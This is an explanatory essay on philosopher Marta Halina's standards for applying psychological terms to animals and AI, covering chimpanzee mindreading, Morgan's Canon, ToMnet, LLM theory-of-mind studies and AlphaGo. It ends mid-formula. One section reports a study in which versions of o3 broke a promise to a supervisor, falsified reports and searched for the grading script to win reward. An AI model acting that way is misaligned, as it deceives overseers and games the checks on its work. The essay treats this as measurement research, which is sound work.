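# Marta Halina on when psychological terms apply to AI systems

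## How researchers decide what an animal's behaviour shows

Marta Halina is a philosopher of science who studies how scientists investigate nonhuman minds and how people can best understand them, whether in animals or in artificial systems. Halina received a PhD from the University of California, San Diego, in 2013, joined the University of Cambridge in 2014, and is now Professor of Philosophy of Science there and a Senior Research Fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Halina draws mostly on comparative cognition, the science that compares the mental abilities of different species. Researchers in that field have argued for decades about what an animal's clever behaviour proves.

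### The chimpanzee debate

Researchers want to know what process produced an animal's behaviour, but quite different processes can produce the same behaviour. The longest dispute over this problem concerns theory of mind (mostly called "mindreading" in Halina's papers), the ability to attribute mental states such as goals, knowledge and beliefs to others. In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They showed a chimpanzee films of a person struggling with a problem, such as food out of reach, and let her pick a photograph of the solution. She usually picked correctly, but an animal that had simply learned what people do next in such situations could have picked correctly too.

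Researchers later took up a narrower, more tractable question, whether chimpanzees know what another individual can and cannot see. Early evidence suggested that they do not. In 1996, Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy reported that chimpanzees begging for food mostly failed to distinguish a person who could see them from one who could not. Around 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues found contrary evidence when they let chimpanzees compete for food and the animals went for pieces that a dominant rival could not see. Other researchers criticised the begging experiment because the chimpanzees had needed hundreds of training trials just to learn that they had to choose between two people. The animals did better when only one person was present at a time.

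Povinelli and other sceptics accepted these results but rejected the interpretation. Their alternative explanation was behaviour reading, in which an animal predicts what others will do from observable regularities, without representing their mental states. A chimpanzee would act the same way whether it reasoned that a rival sees the food and will therefore take it, or followed a rule that rivals take food in their direct line of gaze.

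In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment to test whether chimpanzees understand what others can see or only follow rules about behaviour. A chimpanzee first wears two pairs of goggles that look much the same from the outside, except for an arbitrary feature such as the colour of the rim. One pair is transparent and the other blocks its view. The chimpanzee then meets people wearing the goggles. Because it has never watched anyone behave in them, it has no behavioural rule to follow and can only use its own experience of seeing or not seeing to choose whom to beg from. Katja Karg and colleagues published a version in 2015, using objects that chimpanzees had experienced as either opaque or see-through. The chimpanzees applied that experience to a human competitor when trying to get food, but not in a second task that measured whether they followed a person's gaze.

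A year later Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tested a more demanding ability, understanding that another individual can be wrong. The idea of a false-belief test goes back to philosophers' commentaries on Premack and Woodruff, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021). Krupenye and Kano's team showed films to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked their eyes. In one film a person watches a costumed ape hide in one of two haystacks and then goes away. The costumed ape moves to the other haystack, then leaves the scene, and the person comes back to search. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the person wrongly believed the costumed ape to be, a split that chance would produce about one time in ten. In a second film, about a stolen object hidden in boxes, 17 of 22 looked first where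 the person wrongly believed the object to be, which chance would produce about one time in sixty. In 2019 Kano's team combined this design with the logic of the goggles experiment. Apes that had found a barrier opaque expected the person behind it to hold a false belief, while apes that had found an identical-looking barrier see-through did not.

Before the false-belief films, Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, described a research programme in trouble, whose members struggled to conceive of any alternative to full-blown theory of mind and no longer knew quite what they were looking for. In 2017, Heyes argued that general processes of attention and memory could have directed the apes' gaze, and suggested a control with inanimate objects. Krupenye's group ran this control with a moving shape in place of the person. The apes made far fewer anticipatory looks and showed no significant preference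 for the "correct" side. This is good evidence against one rival explanation, but it doesn't rule out others, and the effect in the first film was weak.

### Why Halina thinks the problem is an ordinary one

The sceptics argue that the usual experiments cannot, even in principle, provide any evidence for theory of mind, because a behavioural rule will always fit the results just as well. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, grants that such a rule is always available but denies that anything follows from this about chimpanzees.

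Animals are not telepathic, so to pass a test of theory of mind, a chimpanzee must infer a mental state from something observable, such as open eyes and a clear view. It must also know what individuals in that mental state tend to do. But an animal that knows both of these things also knows a behavioural rule that links the observable situation directly to the behaviour. Anyone can therefore redescribe every success as the use of that rule. Better experiments will not remove this difficulty, because it arises from what passing the test requires. Halina therefore did not expect any single experiment, however well designed, to rule out the behavioural rule as an explanation, and counted the goggles proposal among several that had failed to do so.

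The philosopher Carl Hempel had described the same pattern in scientific theories generally in 1958. If a theory's unobservable entities serve their purpose, they connect one set of observations with another, so one could drop the entities and state the connection directly. Hempel thought scientists should decide whether to keep the entities by asking whether the theory explains and predicts better with them. The sceptics apply his puzzle to the chimpanzee, as if the chimpanzee were the theorist. The remaining problem is underdetermination, which means that the available evidence fits more than one theory. This is common, and researchers have ordinary ways of coping with it.

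To decide whether chimpanzees understand what others can see, researchers mainly compare results across many experiments. Chimpanzees treat an individual as unable to see when its back is turned, its eyes are closed, or a barrier blocks its view. If these situations share no observable feature but the chimpanzees respond to them all in the same way, the best explanation is that they are tracking what the situations do share, which is that the other individual cannot see. John Stuart Mill called this form of inference the method of agreement.

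The inference is only as strong as the claim that no single cue is common to all the experiments. The philosopher Robert Lurz suggests that chimpanzees may track a "direct line of gaze", a cue that covers many of them. Halina agrees that a cue common to all of them would undermine the case, but replies that experimenters have controlled for the candidates. In one study, chimpanzees had to take account of what a person would be able to see, without any actual gaze to follow. A defender of Lurz's proposal can extend it to lines of gaze that do not yet exist, but a rule extended after the fact to fit each new result predicts nothing. This argument seems right as far as it goes, but its conclusion is modest because Halina uses the sceptics' own minimal definition, on which an animal has theory of mind if one of its internal variables reliably tracks another's mental state and guides its predictions.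 The animal need not think of that state as a representation, so some theorists would not call this theory of mind.

### Null hypotheses and Morgan's Canon

Defenders of behaviour reading called it the "null hypothesis", the explanation that everyone else had to refute, because it is simpler. *Snipping or Editing?*, an article on parsimony in the chimpanzee debate, sets out the usual way of counting the steps in each explanation. Theory of mind places two steps between the rival's behaviour and the chimpanzee's response, a belief about the rival's behaviour and a belief about its mind, while behaviour reading needs only the first.

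*Not Null Enough* (Bausman and Halina, 2018) examines where the word "null" gets its authority. In a statistical test, the null hypothesis is usually that the factor under study made no difference and that background variation accounts for the result. Suppose researchers test whether a drug improves memory. They assign people at random to drug or placebo, so that age and education vary by chance across the two groups, and then measure how much scores vary within each group to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. Researchers conventionally accept a risk of at most 5 per cent of rejecting a true null, but often 20 per cent or more of retaining a false one. This bias towards the null makes sense because everyone agrees that the background variation is real and the experiment has measured it. When researchers fail to reject the null, they ordinarily conclude that they have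 found nothing, not that they have discovered the effects of age and education.

Behaviour reading has none of these features. It is a claim about what causes the chimpanzee's behaviour, and a rather bold one, since the animal must have exactly the rules needed to explain the results of each experiment. Nobody has measured those rules independently. The true statistical nulls in the chimpanzee experiments concern things like trial order and food placement, and researchers have already rejected them before they argue about theory of mind. Bausman and Halina call behaviour reading a "pseudo-null" and find another in ecology, where some theorists treat as the default a model in which differences between species don't affect how common each species is.

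Simplicity alone may not justify privileging the behaviour-reading hypothesis. Statisticians have formal methods that favour simple models, but these count adjustable parameters, and a hypothesis with fewer causes can have more parameters. In Bausman and Halina's ecological example, the supposedly simpler model has three parameters, while one of its rivals has two. They ask defenders of behaviour reading to argue for it on the evidence, as defenders of any other hypothesis must, but they do not conclude that it is false.

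The habit rests on a rule from 1894, when the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that one should not explain an action by a "higher" mental faculty if a "lower" one will do. This rule, which psychologists call Morgan's Canon, now usually serves as a principle of parsimony, though Morgan warned that a simple explanation need not be true. In *Morgan's Canon*, an encyclopedia entry, Halina (2026) points out that "simple" has several meanings that can conflict. For example, assuming fewer mental processes in the chimpanzee may mean assuming more evolutionary changes, if its human relatives have the process in question and the chimpanzee does not.

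Philosophers have criticised the Canon at length, mostly without asking the scientists who use it. Konstantinos Voudouris, Benjamin Farrar, Lucy Cheke and Halina surveyed more than 200 comparative psychologists about it in a study published in 2025. According to Halina's summary, most treated the Canon as a principle of parsimony but did not appear to read it as drawing a line between associative and cognitive explanations, as much of the published literature does. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), an editorial in the same journal issue, interpreted the survey as showing that researchers still value the Canon but apply it less dogmatically than before. In an earlier survey of 210 researchers, *The hidden side of animal cognition research* (2021), over 70 per cent agreed that the Canon is important for interpreting experiments, and many who added comments warned against applying it blindly. Surveys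 record what scientists say they do, which may differ from what they do, but these suggest that some of the philosophical criticism has been aimed at a cruder rule than most researchers hold.

### Associative learning and the trap tube

Associative learning, in which an animal links events with each other or actions with their outcomes, has long been the field's other default explanation. In a well-known attempt to rule it out, Amanda Seed and colleagues (2006) gave eight rooks a transparent tube with food inside and two holes along its length. One hole was a trap, and the other was a similar-looking decoy that did not stop the bird from getting the food. For four birds, the food slid over the decoy, and for the other four it dropped straight through. Seven of the eight learned to solve their tube, and all seven then solved the other version.

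They might, however, have learned only to avoid the hole with a black disc at the bottom, a cue that both tubes shared. So Seed's team built two more tubes in which the former decoys were now traps and no single visual cue worked for both. Each of the seven birds had 20 trials on each tube. Six failed, but one, Guillem, solved both, and the team tentatively suggested that Guillem might have understood the unobservable causal features of the task.

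By the usual standard, Guillem had ruled out the associative explanation, but Halina (2022) argues in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* that the experiment ruled out only a weak version of it. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka describe a much stronger form, "unlimited associative learning", which they attribute to almost all vertebrates and some invertebrates. An animal with this ability can link new combinations of features and actions, connect events separated in time, and build new associations on old ones.

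Such an animal faces a problem, because the world offers endless things to associate. On Ginsburg and Jablonka's account, the animal's brain constantly predicts what its senses will register next, and the animal learns when the predictions fail. It gives more weight to errors that have been reliable guides in the past. Young crows and their relatives spend much of their time handling objects. In their experience, solid things never pass through one another and unsupported things fall, but the colours of barriers vary with no consequence. A rook should therefore already have expectations about solidity and support when it comes to the tube, and should find arbitrary colour cues harder to learn. This is enough to explain Guillem's success, but Halina notes that it remains a puzzle why the other six failed.

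One might object that this is associative learning in name only, because a system that builds layered internal models of hidden causes and uses them in unfamiliar situations sounds much like one that reasons about causes. This objection is strong, but it helps Halina's case more than it hurts it. If the strongest associative account and a modest causal account describe nearly the same animal, then researchers ask a poor question when they design an experiment to reject one in favour of the other. Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, goes further and treats the whole division as an artefact of how psychologists come up with their hypotheses.

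Halina therefore recommends that researchers consider more hypotheses, including mixed ones, rather than run yet more experiments to rule out association. Researchers already know that most vertebrates can learn by association, and Halina accepts that this may make association the better explanation when causal reasoning is the only alternative. The 2026 entry likewise allows that the Canon may be useful where a species is known to have the simpler ability. This position is softer than rejecting defaults outright, but it is consistent, because it favours the simpler explanation for the evidence behind it and not for its simplicity.

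### Signature testing

When researchers consider more hypotheses about a behaviour, they need experiments that can tell them apart, and an animal's success at a task is rarely enough to do so. In *Kinds of Intelligence*, an unpublished 2021 draft, Halina describes American arcades where customers played noughts and crosses against a chicken and almost never won. The chicken pecked a switch when a light came on, and a circuit chose the move. Halina argues that "intelligence" is an umbrella term, useful for referring to a broad class of phenomena but too general for detailed scientific work, which should focus on particular abilities and the mechanisms behind them.

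Halina endorses signature testing, an alternative from Alex Taylor, Amalia Bastos, Rachael Brown and Colin Allen. Researchers using this method infer how an animal solves a task from its pattern of errors, biases and limits. Two animals that solve a problem by the same process should also make the same kinds of errors.

Seed's team raised the possibility that the rook Guillem understood that solid objects block one another without understanding gravity, since young children can also have one kind of knowledge without the other. Passing the trap-tube test cannot show whether this is so. A researcher could instead build one series of tubes in which only solid barriers matter and another in which the food is lost only if it falls, and vary the colours and shapes in both. A bird that understands only solidity should do well on the first series and err on the second. If it has learned a visual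 cue, its errors should follow that cue across both series. A bird with a general grasp of physical causes should have no special trouble with either. If the bird relies on unlimited associative learning, its errors should depend on what it handled while growing up, so a rook raised with few loose objects should do worse. Each hypothesis now makes a prediction that could prove false, which was never required of the behavioural rules in the chimpanzee debate.

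Researchers have begun to work this way. Bastos and Taylor tested kea, large parrots from New Zealand, for three signatures of a general ability to reason about probabilities. The birds watched a person take one token from each of two jars, hiding one in each hand, and then picked a hand to try to get the rewarding kind. They chose by the proportion of rewarding tokens in each jar rather than the number, accounted for a barrier that put some tokens out of reach, and adjusted for a person who had shown a preference for one kind. Halina's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, lists this result first among surprising animal abilities.

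Patterns of error are still behaviour, and more than one process may produce the same pattern. Halina (2024), in *Animal Minds*, a short book on whether animals reason about things they cannot observe, such as forces and mental states, supports signature testing but argues that the field should also draw more on neuroscience and biology. This builds on the 2015 paper, which listed fit with what is known about the brain as one of the grounds for choosing between theory of mind and behaviour reading. Two hypotheses that predict the same choices and mistakes may still differ over which brain structures the animal needs, how the ability develops, or which related species should share it. Such evidence also needs interpretation, because researchers must first have reason to connect a brain structure with a mental process, and that reason often comes from behaviour. It still helps, because an explanation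 that must also fit the animal's brain and ancestry is much harder to save than one that only has to fit one experiment at a time.

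## The case for care with rich psychological terms

In 2019 Halina applied these standards of evidence to AI in a short article, *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, written with Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the same Cambridge research centre. Shevlin and Halina (2019) observed that few AI researchers would literally attribute beliefs or feelings to machines, but that more and more of them described their systems in psychological terms. They asked researchers to take care with one class of these terms, rather than to stop using them, because loose use muddles communication between the sciences, encourages unjustified conclusions about a machine's moral or intellectual status, and may hide kinds of processing that animals do not share.

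### Three classes of term

Some words, such as "memory" and "reinforcement", have separate technical meanings in psychology and computing, and Shevlin and Halina think people are unlikely to confuse the two. Others, such as "learning" and "behaviour", are so broad that they apply to machines without much argument. Shevlin and Halina call the rest "rich psychological terms". These include awareness, perception, agency and theory of mind, and they have long and disputed histories in cognitive science.

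These boundaries are not very firm. "Reinforcement" is an awkward example of a word with separate histories, because its histories in psychology and computer science are connected. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) recount in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that behaviourist research on reinforcement influenced learning algorithms in computer science, and those algorithms later helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine neurons do. "Agent" belongs to two classes at once. Computer scientists have long used it for any system that selects actions in response to inputs, which is a clear case of a separate technical sense. But Google describes its AI agents as showing reasoning, planning and memory, with some autonomy to make decisions, and journalists ask who is to blame when agents go wrong.

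So a word's class depends on who uses it and for whom. A programmer who reads "agent" in a technical paper will not conclude that the program can bear responsibility, but a legislator might. Shevlin and Halina's argument still holds, since all three of their reasons concern the conclusions people draw from words, but no fixed list can identify every risky term.

### ToMnet and the standards of evidence

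Psychologists already disagree about when a term like "theory of mind" applies to a chimpanzee. If AI researchers apply the term on weaker evidence, comparisons between animals and machines will be misleading. Shevlin and Halina's main example is a network whose makers, they think, handled it well.

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built a neural network called ToMnet to predict what other programs would do. These programs, "agents" in the technical sense, moved around a small grid containing walls and four coloured objects. The team had trained each agent to reach a marker and then collect its preferred object. In the main false-belief experiment, each agent received information only about the five-by-five block of squares around it, though it had some memory of earlier steps. The team trained ToMnet on 40 agents to predict what each would do next, given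 recordings of four of its past episodes and the full state of the current grid. They then tested it on 40 other agents.

The test copied the Sally-Anne task, in which a child watches someone move Sally's marble while Sally is away and must say where Sally will look for it. In the grid version, an agent passed its preferred object on the way to a marker, and when it reached the marker, the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent mostly did not return to the object's old location if the swap happened within its field of view, but it did return if the swap happened outside it. ToMnet, which had data on the whole grid, predicted both patterns. In a broader version of the test, it made much the same predictions even when its training recordings contained no swaps. But it did not distinguish sharply between swaps just inside and just outside an agent's view, and it overestimated how much distant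 swaps would affect the agent's behavior.

Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded from their system, ToMnet, that a theory of mind that includes false beliefs can arise simply from observing competent agents. Shevlin and Halina reply that psychologists would call this behaviour reading, because ToMnet had learned from the behaviour of a population of agents and a rule about observable facts would give the right answers. One such rule is that an agent returns to where its preferred object was when the two were last within two squares of each other. Shevlin and Halina still count the work as a success because it drew on the theories and tests of cognitive science and showed that a system can pass a traditional test of theory of mind by reading behaviour alone. Psychologists had suspected this but could not demonstrate it in animals, because they never know an animal's full learning history.

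This verdict is in tension with Halina's own view that the mere availability of such a rule proves nothing. On the 2015 paper's minimal definition, ToMnet would have a theory of mind if one of its internal variables reliably tracked what an agent takes to be true and guided ToMnet's predictions. That is not far-fetched, since one part of the network is designed to summarise the agent's current state.

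The test's lack of variety is a better reason for doubt. The chimpanzee experiments blocked the other individual's view in several unrelated ways, but in the grid only distance kept an agent from registering a swap, so one cue was enough to pass. Shevlin and Halina's lesson also depends on their classification being right. If somebody found a variable in ToMnet that tracks agents' beliefs, the experiment would no longer show that behaviour reading is enough.

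Shevlin and Halina grant that AI researchers can look inside their systems in a way that animal researchers cannot, but give two reasons not to overrate this access when deciding whether a psychological term applies. Neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the people who build them. More fundamentally, cognitive scientists do not agree on which processes make up theory of mind or perception in adult humans, so even with a complete description of a machine, researchers would have no agreed pattern to compare it with.

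The second point would hold even if interpretation became easy, and it also counts against hasty denials that a psychological term applies. LaCroix and colleagues object to the word "hallucination" because language models have no perceptual systems and generate text by statistical prediction. The lack of perceptual systems is a relevant difference, but "statistical prediction" describes how a model produces its output and does not by itself show which psychological concepts fail to apply.

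The philosopher Daniel Dennett would question the search for a hidden process. He distinguished three ways to predict a system: from its physical make-up, from what its designers built it to do, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation. People use the third method, the "intentional stance", on a chess computer because the other two are impractical. In Dennett's view, if the method works reliably across many situations, the system really does have beliefs. Citing Dennett, Rabinowitz and colleagues similarly write that people's understanding of one another is measured by how well it supports prediction and planning, not by how closely it matches the workings of the brain.

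But prediction is also a good reason for care. Anyone who says that a system has a belief is predicting how it will act in many situations besides the test, and a system that has learned one narrow cue will fail in some of them. Shevlin and Halina could accept Dennett's standard and still ask for broader tests than a single grid. His objection would still apply to anyone who withheld the word "belief" from a system that passed them all.

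### Moral and legal status

As their second reason, Shevlin and Halina suggest that some rich psychological terms, and perhaps all of them, are thick, meaning that they both describe and evaluate, as "cruel" does. One of their examples is "intrinsically motivated agents". In machine learning this usually means that a program's reward comes partly from something internal, such as reaching a subgoal, and not only from the task itself, but a reader may conclude that the program has desires, or even some moral responsibility. Researchers have also credited programs with "imagination" for using a learned model of their environment to simulate the results of actions, and a reader may think of the insight behind great human discoveries.

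"Thick" may be too strong a word for these cases. Calling someone cruel already criticises them, but calling something an agent neither praises nor blames it. The moral conclusion needs a further premise, such as that agents are responsible for what they do. Readers may supply that premise without noticing, so the practical risk is much the same. But if the evaluation comes from a separate premise, a writer can state that premise and reject it.

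LaCroix and colleagues doubt that disclaimers work. They coined the word "glosslighting" for using a term that evokes its familiar meaning but has a technical definition the speaker can retreat to if challenged. Speakers can do this unintentionally. The group argues that researchers who can foresee the misunderstanding are still responsible for it, even if they add a footnote or scare quotes. Shevlin and Halina appeal to researchers' self-interest instead of blaming them for sensational reporting. They warn that misunderstandings can lead to moral panics, bad laws and funding cuts when the technology disappoints.

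Neither argument has enough evidence that words mislead people. LaCroix and colleagues rely largely on headlines and company statements, which show that the vocabulary spreads but not what readers come to believe. In experiments, people explain a robot's actions with the same kinds of reasons they give for human actions, but they reciprocate less with an AI system than with a human stranger. These mixed results make it doubtful that human terms simply fool the public.

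It also weakens the common defence that official phrases like "trustworthy AI" match how the public already thinks. Someone we trust in the full sense can betray us, whereas a car that breaks down only disappoints its owner. There is little evidence that people think AI systems can betray them, so "reliable" would usually be the safer word.

The strongest objection to this reason for care is that caution has drawbacks too. For much of the twentieth century, behaviourists avoided mental terms for animals, and the primatologist Frans de Waal later coined "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see humanlike traits in them. The early begging experiments probably led researchers to underrate chimpanzees. If a being can suffer, wrongly denying that it has a mind does moral harm. Refusing to say that an AI system deceives could also delay people in recognising a danger.

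The best reply is to apply the same care to denials. Shevlin and Halina do not say this explicitly. They warn almost entirely against applying terms too readily, although they allow that machines may soon literally have some of these capacities. Halina's work with Bausman on null hypotheses fills this gap, because it implies that "It is only a program" is a hypothesis that needs evidence like any other.

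### New words for new kinds of processing

Shevlin and Halina call their third reason the most speculative. If researchers are too quick to describe machines in familiar terms, they may miss new kinds of information processing that deserve their own names. Their example is machine vision. In 2019, artificial systems typically needed far more training examples to recognise an object than people or animals do. Small, deliberate changes to an image could cause absurd errors, such as mistaking a toaster for an emu. The systems were often poor at applying what they had learned from photographs to cartoons, but they were fast and already outperformed people on some medical images. Shevlin and Halina suggest that a new concept might capture this profile better than "perception" does. Psychologists have added terms to everyday vocabulary before, such as "implicit bias" and "motivated reasoning".

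Some of these contrasts are out of date. Large models trained on varied data can now often learn a new category from one or a few examples, or from a description in words. They can do this only after training on hundreds of millions of images, so the 2019 article's contrast in training examples still holds for the initial training, but often not for learning a new category afterward. CLIP, an image model OpenAI released in 2021, also did far better on sketches and artistic renderings than standard image classifiers had. The contrast in vulnerability to doctored images has held up better, although Shevlin and Halina cited evidence that such images can also fool people who see them only briefly.

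A name coined in 2019 for the peculiarities of machine vision would thus have fitted later systems badly, which is a practical reason to keep the old words and treat them as metaphors. Researchers can draw inferences from the word "perception", for instance that the system will recognise a cat in a drawing, and test them one by one. LaCroix and colleagues accept that metaphors can be productive in this way when they are provisional and limited, but they worry that the metaphors now spread beyond the experts who know their limits.

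In the 1970s the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed that programmers give a part of a program a meaningless name like G0034 and see whether they could convince anyone that it implemented some understanding. This is good discipline for programmers, but a meaningless name gives researchers no inferences to test. Replacing a word with a new one is worthwhile once so many of the inferences drawn from the old word have failed that it misleads experts too.

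### Theory of mind in language models

Large language models revived the dispute over theory of mind. Their training text contains countless stories about mistaken people, so researchers need to know whether a right answer reflects more than a familiar pattern. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews two early studies with conflicting results. Michal Kosinski had an assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman made small changes to such tasks. In one, a bag contains popcorn but is labelled "chocolate", and Ullman made the bag transparent so that the person in the story could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often still answered as if the person held a false belief. Researchers use signature testing to look for this kind of error, because it suggests that the answer followed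 the form of the story.

Two studies from 2026 tested newer models and interpreted them differently. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used games instead of stories. They ran 2,099 sessions with language models and compared the results with those of 251 people. In one game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to the player over 150 rounds. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, people averaged 0.55 and GPT-5 averaged 0.53, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.37 and shirked in about 95 per cent of rounds, but when the team had it predict the employer's choice before making its own, its average rose to 0.56.

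In the second game, people and GPT-5 each played rock-paper-scissors against algorithms of three levels of sophistication, with neutral letters in place of the three words. GPT-5 outscored people at every level. As the algorithms became more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly while GPT-5's rose.

Sohail and colleagues then tested which formal model of decision-making best fitted each player's choices. In the employee game, the best fit for both people and GPT-5 was a model in which the player also anticipates how its own moves will influence the opponent. The team calls this a clear signature of mentalising, their word for using theory of mind to guide one's choices.

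The method resembles signature testing, but the mentalising model that best fitted GPT-5 changed its choice in only 43 per cent of rounds, compared with GPT-5's 53 per cent. The same model also best fitted Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though Gemini did worse than chance when the team had it predict the employer's choices. The opponents were algorithms, so a player could do well by working out the rule behind their moves, without attributing beliefs to them. The games show that GPT-5 adapts to such opponents at least as well as people do, but not whether it does so through theory of mind or behaviour reading.

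de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, stayed with stories. They compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to generate intermediate steps before they answer. The tests included false-belief tasks, seven stories involving things like sarcasm and double bluff, and questions about what one character believes another wants. The team also wrote fresh tasks on the principles behind Ullman's changes, in case the originals had entered the training data, and scored the models' explanations as well as their answers. Reasoning models coped better with changes to the wording and to the tasks. The team attributes this to greater reliability in finding the right solution, and not to a new form of reasoning about minds.

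The two teams disagree less than it seems. Sohail and colleagues ask which strategy a model's choices reveal, while de Haan and colleagues ask what reasoning training added, and that training could have made a model more reliable at a strategy it already had. De Haan and colleagues also say they treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it, which is close to Dennett's position. Their tests don't provide evidence of a particular process. Ullman's results no longer describe the best models, but answering the question behind them, whether a model tracks what a character can see or some feature of the text, would require many more situations that share no cue.

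### What "belief" and "seeking" can mean in an experiment

A study of reward-seeking shows how researchers can give rich terms a testable meaning. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One model might learn to do what the developers intended, and another to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. The two models act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, which is the same problem chimpanzee researchers faced.

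Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from several stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that wants honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. The documents described these preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so the copies could not simply imitate an example.

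In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they said that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. In a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, the documents again affected the late version more than the early one.

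In this study, a "belief" is information from the documents that changes what the model does, not just what it can recite. "Reward-seeking" is the degree to which the model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. An earlier version of the experiment shows why Højmark and colleagues needed to contrast two parties. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then given it documents in which European law favoured a certain coding style. In its written reasoning, the model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and it adopted the style. Changing a single belief therefore could not show whom the model was trying to please. The result also supports using the word "belief", because the new information combined with other information to guide action, as beliefs do.

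LaCroix and colleagues list "beliefs", "preferences" and "goals" among the terms prone to glosslighting, and a reader who sees only the phrase "reward-seeking" may well imagine a craving. But the definition ties the phrase to a measurement that could have come out differently, and Højmark and colleagues limit it to the kinds of task they tested. They checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it mostly identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still appeared to favour the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The rise over training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks, and the extra training on documents may have had undetected side effects.

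Researchers can also check each inference that "seeking" suggests separately. A seeker should change course when it learns that the reward lies elsewhere, and the late version of o3 did. A seeker should also look for information about how to get the reward, and in some tests versions of o3 searched for the grading script in up to a third of samples. A human seeker may also want the reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately leave open whether a reward-seeking model does, because they would also count a model that pursues high scores only to avoid modification by its developers.

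## Does AlphaGo show insight?

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players of the board game Go. Professionals and AI researchers called its play creative. In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, Halina (2021) asked whether AlphaGo solves problems creatively by the standards psychologists apply to animals. She concluded that it has one of the two main capacities behind animal insight but lacks the other.

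### Creative products and creative processes

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines a creative product as an idea or artefact that is novel, surprising and valuable. AlphaGo's moves easily meet this definition. Go players had learned to place stones on the third line from the edge to gain territory and on the fourth to gain influence, and a proverb called the second line "the route to defeat". AlphaGo played its most famous move against Lee, move 37, on the fifth line, and it also crawled successfully along the second. It often broke off local exchanges earlier than professionals thought wise.

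A lucky guess can also be novel, surprising and valuable, so such moves do not show how the program found them. Halina therefore turns to psychologists, who speak of insight when an animal reaches a complete solution to a new problem without trial and error. They regularly explain insight by two capacities. One is mental scenario building, or trying out possible actions internally before acting. The other is domain-general understanding, or knowledge of properties such as rigidity and weight that applies to new kinds of problem. In a classic experiment, people receive a candle, matches and a box of tacks and must attach the lit candle to a wall. Few think of tacking the box to the wall as a shelf, because they see it only as a container. Psychologists call this bias functional fixedness, and people can overcome it by thinking about the box's physical properties instead of its usual use.

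The biologist Bernd Heinrich tested ravens with food hanging from a perch on a long string. To reach the food, a bird must repeatedly pull up a length of string and hold it down with a foot. In 1995 Heinrich described a raven that pecked at the string a few times and then suddenly performed the whole sequence of about thirty steps without an error on its first trial. A bird that had simulated the sequence beforehand would do this, but so might a bird that kept pulling because it saw the food come closer. Alex Taylor and colleagues found support for the second explanation in 2010, when New Caledonian crows did worse if they could not easily watch the food approach.

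A New Caledonian crow called Betty seemed to show both capacities. In a 2002 experiment at Oxford, she had to choose between a straight wire and a hooked one to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. When another crow flew off with the hooked wire, Betty bent the straight one into a hook and used that. She had no earlier experience of wire, so researchers thought she might understand what hooks do and might have planned the solution.

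Later evidence weakened the case for Betty's insight. She sometimes modified a tool and then tried to use the wrong end. In 2016, Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that making hooked tools is part of the species' natural behaviour. Two years later, St Clair and colleagues found that the crows get food faster with hooked tools than with straight ones, whatever the material, which suggests that evolution has favoured making hooked tools. Betty may have followed an inherited routine, although researchers do not yet know how flexible it is.

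### How AlphaGo chooses a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo narrows the search with two neural networks. The policy network learned from 28.4 million positions in games between strong human players. It estimates how likely an expert is to play each legal move, and its top choice matched the human's about 57 per cent of the time. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from 30 million positions in games that the program played against itself. Each position came from a different game, because a network trained on whole games had memorised their results instead of learning to judge positions.

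AlphaGo combines the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of possible continuations. Each simulation has four steps:

1. **Selection:** starting from the current position, the program follows promising moves through the tree until it reaches the edge of what it has explored.
2. **Expansion:** it adds a new position to the tree, and the policy network gives each possible next move a prior probability.
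3. **Evaluation:** it averages two judgements of the position, one from the value network and one from a very fast playout, in which a simpler policy chooses moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. **Backup:** it uses the result to update its record of every move that led to the position.

During selection, the program picks the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

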